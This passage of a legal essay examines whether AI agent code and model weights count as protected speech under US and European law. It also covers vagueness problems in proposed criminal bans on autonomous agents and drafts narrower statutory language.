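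For now, whether the programmer's 100-line loop is protected depends partly on where a case is heard. In Ohio the loop is speech because it is source code. In New York it is probably speech, but the government may restrict what the loop does. In New Jersey the programmer would first have to prove that the loop expresses something. That should not be hard if it came with a tutorial on how agents work, but it would be harder if it came in a sealed installer for people who never look at code.

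### What a model writes

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the maker of the chatbot Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had used it heavily, died by suicide. The company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the chatbot's output was speech that its users had a right to receive.

Judge Anne Conway refused on 21 May 2025. She accepted that the company could rely on its users' rights, as a beer seller had once been allowed to challenge a law that barred young men from buying its beer. But she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The company had compared the chatbot with video games and social media, which the First Amendment protects, without explaining how they were alike.

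TLPC, a technology law clinic at the University of Colorado, had argued in a brief that a language model's text is not speech because it comes from statistical methods and has no human intent behind it. Free-speech advocates wanted an immediate appeal, and FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) called Conway's analysis "cursory" and objected that she had started by presuming the words were not expressive. FIRE has the better argument about readers' rights. People have a right to read a pamphlet whether or not they know who wrote it, and a government that could censor every AI-written answer about politics would control much of what people read. But the order was only a preliminary ruling by one trial judge, and *How US Courts Are Shaping the Legal Framework for AI* notes that the parties have since agreed to settle, so no appeals court will review it.

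The dispute affects some definitions of a prohibited agent more than others. The first test in the Sanders–Casar bill could ban a model that only answers questions, so the model's users could claim that the law deprives them of information. A cap on unapproved payments wouldn't restrict the same model's answers, and a payment isn't speech merely because the software that made it can also write essays.

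### Whether model weights are speech

No American appeals court has decided whether publishing a model's weights is speech. The best argument that it is starts with the developer's choices. In *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, Barthold (2026) argues that selecting training data, setting alignment goals and designing guardrails are editorial decisions, like those the Supreme Court protected for social media companies in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). The weights store the results of those decisions, so a developer could compare them to an anthology that reflects its editor's taste. Researchers also publish weights so others can examine them and check their results. Fletcher relied on a similar exchange among cryptographers when she ruled for Bernstein.

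The best argument against protecting weights as speech is that nobody wrote them or can read them. They are billions of numbers that training adjusted automatically, and most people download them to run the model. Even the generous test in *Corley* requires information that a human can understand. Krause pointed out that courts treat aeronautical charts as products, like a compass, because pilots rely on them, and most users rely on weights in a similar way. In *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether a person has made an expressive choice when a company leaves decisions to an AI tool.

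The second argument seems stronger for a large commercial model, and the first for a small model that a university publishes with a paper about its inner workings. Krause's test could allow both results. A publisher would gain little by arguing that weights are just an inert file. Defense Distributed described its files as "mere information stores" that do not run by themselves, but its complaint still failed. DeCSS also did nothing until someone ran it.

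Even if weights are speech, a ban on publishing them that targets what they do would probably get intermediate scrutiny, and it might be easier to defend than a ban on publishing loops. Few organisations can train a leading model, so stopping them from publishing one could keep it out of circulation, whereas nobody can recall the copies after publication. Thousands of people can write a 100-line loop, so banning its publication would remove little danger. A ban on weights would be harder to defend at the last step of the test, because the weights of a permitted model also power translation and research. The government would need evidence that the particular model is dangerous enough to justify losing those uses.

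### Criminal laws that are too vague

The rule against vague laws comes from the constitutional guarantee of due process and applies whether or not a law restricts speech. A criminal law is void if it does not give an ordinary person fair notice of what it prohibits, or if it has so few standards that it invites discriminatory enforcement. Courts apply the rule more strictly when a law restricts speech.

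In *United States v. Williams* (2008), the Supreme Court explained that a law is vague when it is unclear *what fact* the prosecution has to prove, not merely when that fact is sometimes hard to prove. Whether a defendant approved a payment may be difficult to establish, but the question is clear. Courts have struck down laws that depended on whether conduct was "annoying," which is a matter of opinion.

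Defense Distributed argued that "may be used" was too vague because a file that is useful to one programmer may be useless to another. Krause disagreed because the law covered only certain kinds of digital files, and only those able to program a printer to make a gun or its parts. Whether a file could do that was a technical question that a jury could answer.

Some phrases from AI proposals would do worse than others in an American criminal statute.

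| Phrase | What the prosecution must prove | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| "More than 20 consecutive payments without a person's approval" | A number, and whether anyone approved | Clear, if the statute defines approval |
| "Material autonomy", as ControlAI's British draft defines it | That no person had specified or approved the research before "each material stage" | Probably survives, but "stage" needs a definition |
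| "Can easily be modified" | How much work a change would take, and for whom | At risk without a limit on time, cost and skill |
| "Without meaningful human control", undefined | How much control is enough | At serious risk |

American courts have long applied the word "material" to false statements in fraud and securities cases, so it is less troubling than it looks. Without ControlAI's definition, though, "material autonomy" would be nearly as open-ended as "meaningful human control", because nobody could say how much autonomy is material.

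The phrase "can easily be modified" resembles the New Jersey law's "may be used", but that law named the one function that mattered, whereas a model can be modified to do almost anything. A Texas judge has held that the federal test for "readily" convertible gun kits is too vague, although other courts may disagree.

A test of what a system *could* do in a suitable scaffold also raises a vagueness problem. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a sentencing clause that made judges imagine the typical version of a crime and estimate its risk, instead of looking at what the defendant had done. A jury would face much the same task if it had to imagine a scaffold nobody has built and estimate how independently a model would act in it. The statute could avoid this by specifying a test scaffold.

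Requiring proof that the defendant acted knowingly would help, but it wouldn't make an undefined phrase clear, because the jury would still have to decide what the defendant was supposed to know.

### A statute that says "publish or operate"

Suppose Congress passes the following law, with a maximum sentence of ten years: "No person shall publish or operate a prohibited agent. A prohibited agent is an AI system that acts with material autonomy, or any code or model that can easily be modified to do so."

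The ban on "publishing" would probably fail a First Amendment challenge. It covers the programmer's loop, a textbook that prints the loop and a researcher who posts it to explain a security flaw. The government could argue, as in *Corley*, that it is targeting only what the code does. But the loop is already on thousands of computers, so the ban would do little to reduce the harm, and it would silence many people who never run an agent. Under *McCullen*, the government would also have to explain why punishing the people who run dangerous agents is not enough.

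The ban on operating agents should mostly survive a free-speech challenge, because letting software spend money is conduct. A court might make an exception for someone whose agent posts political messages on their behalf, since those messages are the owner's speech. The definition is a larger problem for this ban. It doesn't explain "material autonomy", and its wording on easy modification could make a café owner a criminal for running an ordinary chatbot.

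A redraft could separate the targets.

1. No person may knowingly run an AI agent that performs more than 20 listed acts in a row unless a person has seen and approved them. The listed acts are making a payment, signing a contract, running code on another person's computer and copying a model's weights to a new computer.
2. No company may knowingly sell access to an agent that its customers can set to exceed this limit.
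3. No person may distribute a ready-to-run agent that they know is built to exceed the limit, if their purpose is for others to use it that way.
4. Publishing code, weights or research is otherwise lawful under this Act.

The first clause doesn't cover posting text, so it doesn't restrict the owner's opinions, and a jury can count the acts it does cover. The second clause regulates a product and has some support from the Recurrence ruling, although that case concerned registration, which is less restrictive than a ban.

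The third clause adapts a test that Lewis Kaplan, the trial judge in *Corley*, devised for links. He required clear evidence that the people responsible for the link knew the forbidden program was on the linked site, knew it was unlawful to offer, and created or kept the link to spread it. The clause would cover a company that sells a shopping kit with approvals switched off and advertises that fact, but not the programmer, whose loop works with any tool and any number of approvals.

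A real drawback of this redraft is that when someone builds a prohibited agent at home from published parts, only that person will have broken the law. If Congress considers a certain kind of model too dangerous to release at all, it could add a narrow clause restricting the release of weights for models that a specified test has shown can, for example, break into other computers and copy themselves there without help. The government would have to present the test results in court.

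If the clause required a licence before publication, it would also need the safeguards that the old encryption rules in Bernstein's case lacked. The agency might have 30 days to decide, after which publication would be lawful unless the government went to court and proved the danger. Many developers would find this slow, but it would give officials much less power than the encryption rules did.

### Article 10 in Europe

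Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom to "receive and impart information and ideas". The Convention binds 46 countries, including Britain and every EU member. The European Court of Human Rights has no leading case on whether code or model weights are expression. But it interprets the article broadly and would probably spend less time on that question than American judges have.

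Sweden convicted two founders of the file-sharing site The Pirate Bay of helping users to infringe copyright. In *Neij and Sunde Kolmisoppi v. Sweden* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that running the site fell within Article 10, which protects freedom of expression, because it helped people to share information. The court still rejected their complaint, despite prison sentences and damages of about €5 million, because Sweden had good reasons to protect copyright and the material was not political debate.

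Under Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a restriction must be "prescribed by law", pursue a listed aim such as national security, public safety or preventing crime, and be "necessary in a democratic society", which mainly means proportionate. The European Court of Human Rights applies the same tests to laws that target content and laws that target function. It considers the whole restriction, including the severity of the punishment, and leaves governments some room for judgment. A ban on publishing the most dangerous weights might therefore be easier to defend under Article 10 than under the First Amendment, though a ten-year sentence for posting a teaching example would be difficult to defend under either.

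The rule on vagueness is also somewhat less strict. In *Sunday Times v. United Kingdom* (1979), the court required laws to be precise enough for people to foresee the consequences of their actions, "if need be with appropriate advice". It expects professionals to take particular care, so an AI company could not easily object that it needed a lawyer to understand "material autonomy", though a hobbyist would have a stronger objection.

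British judges also have less power over legislation than American ones. If Parliament banned the publication of agent software and the ban violated Article 10, a court would first try to interpret the Act compatibly with the Convention. If it could not, a higher court could declare the Act incompatible, but the ban would stay in force until ministers or Parliament changed it.
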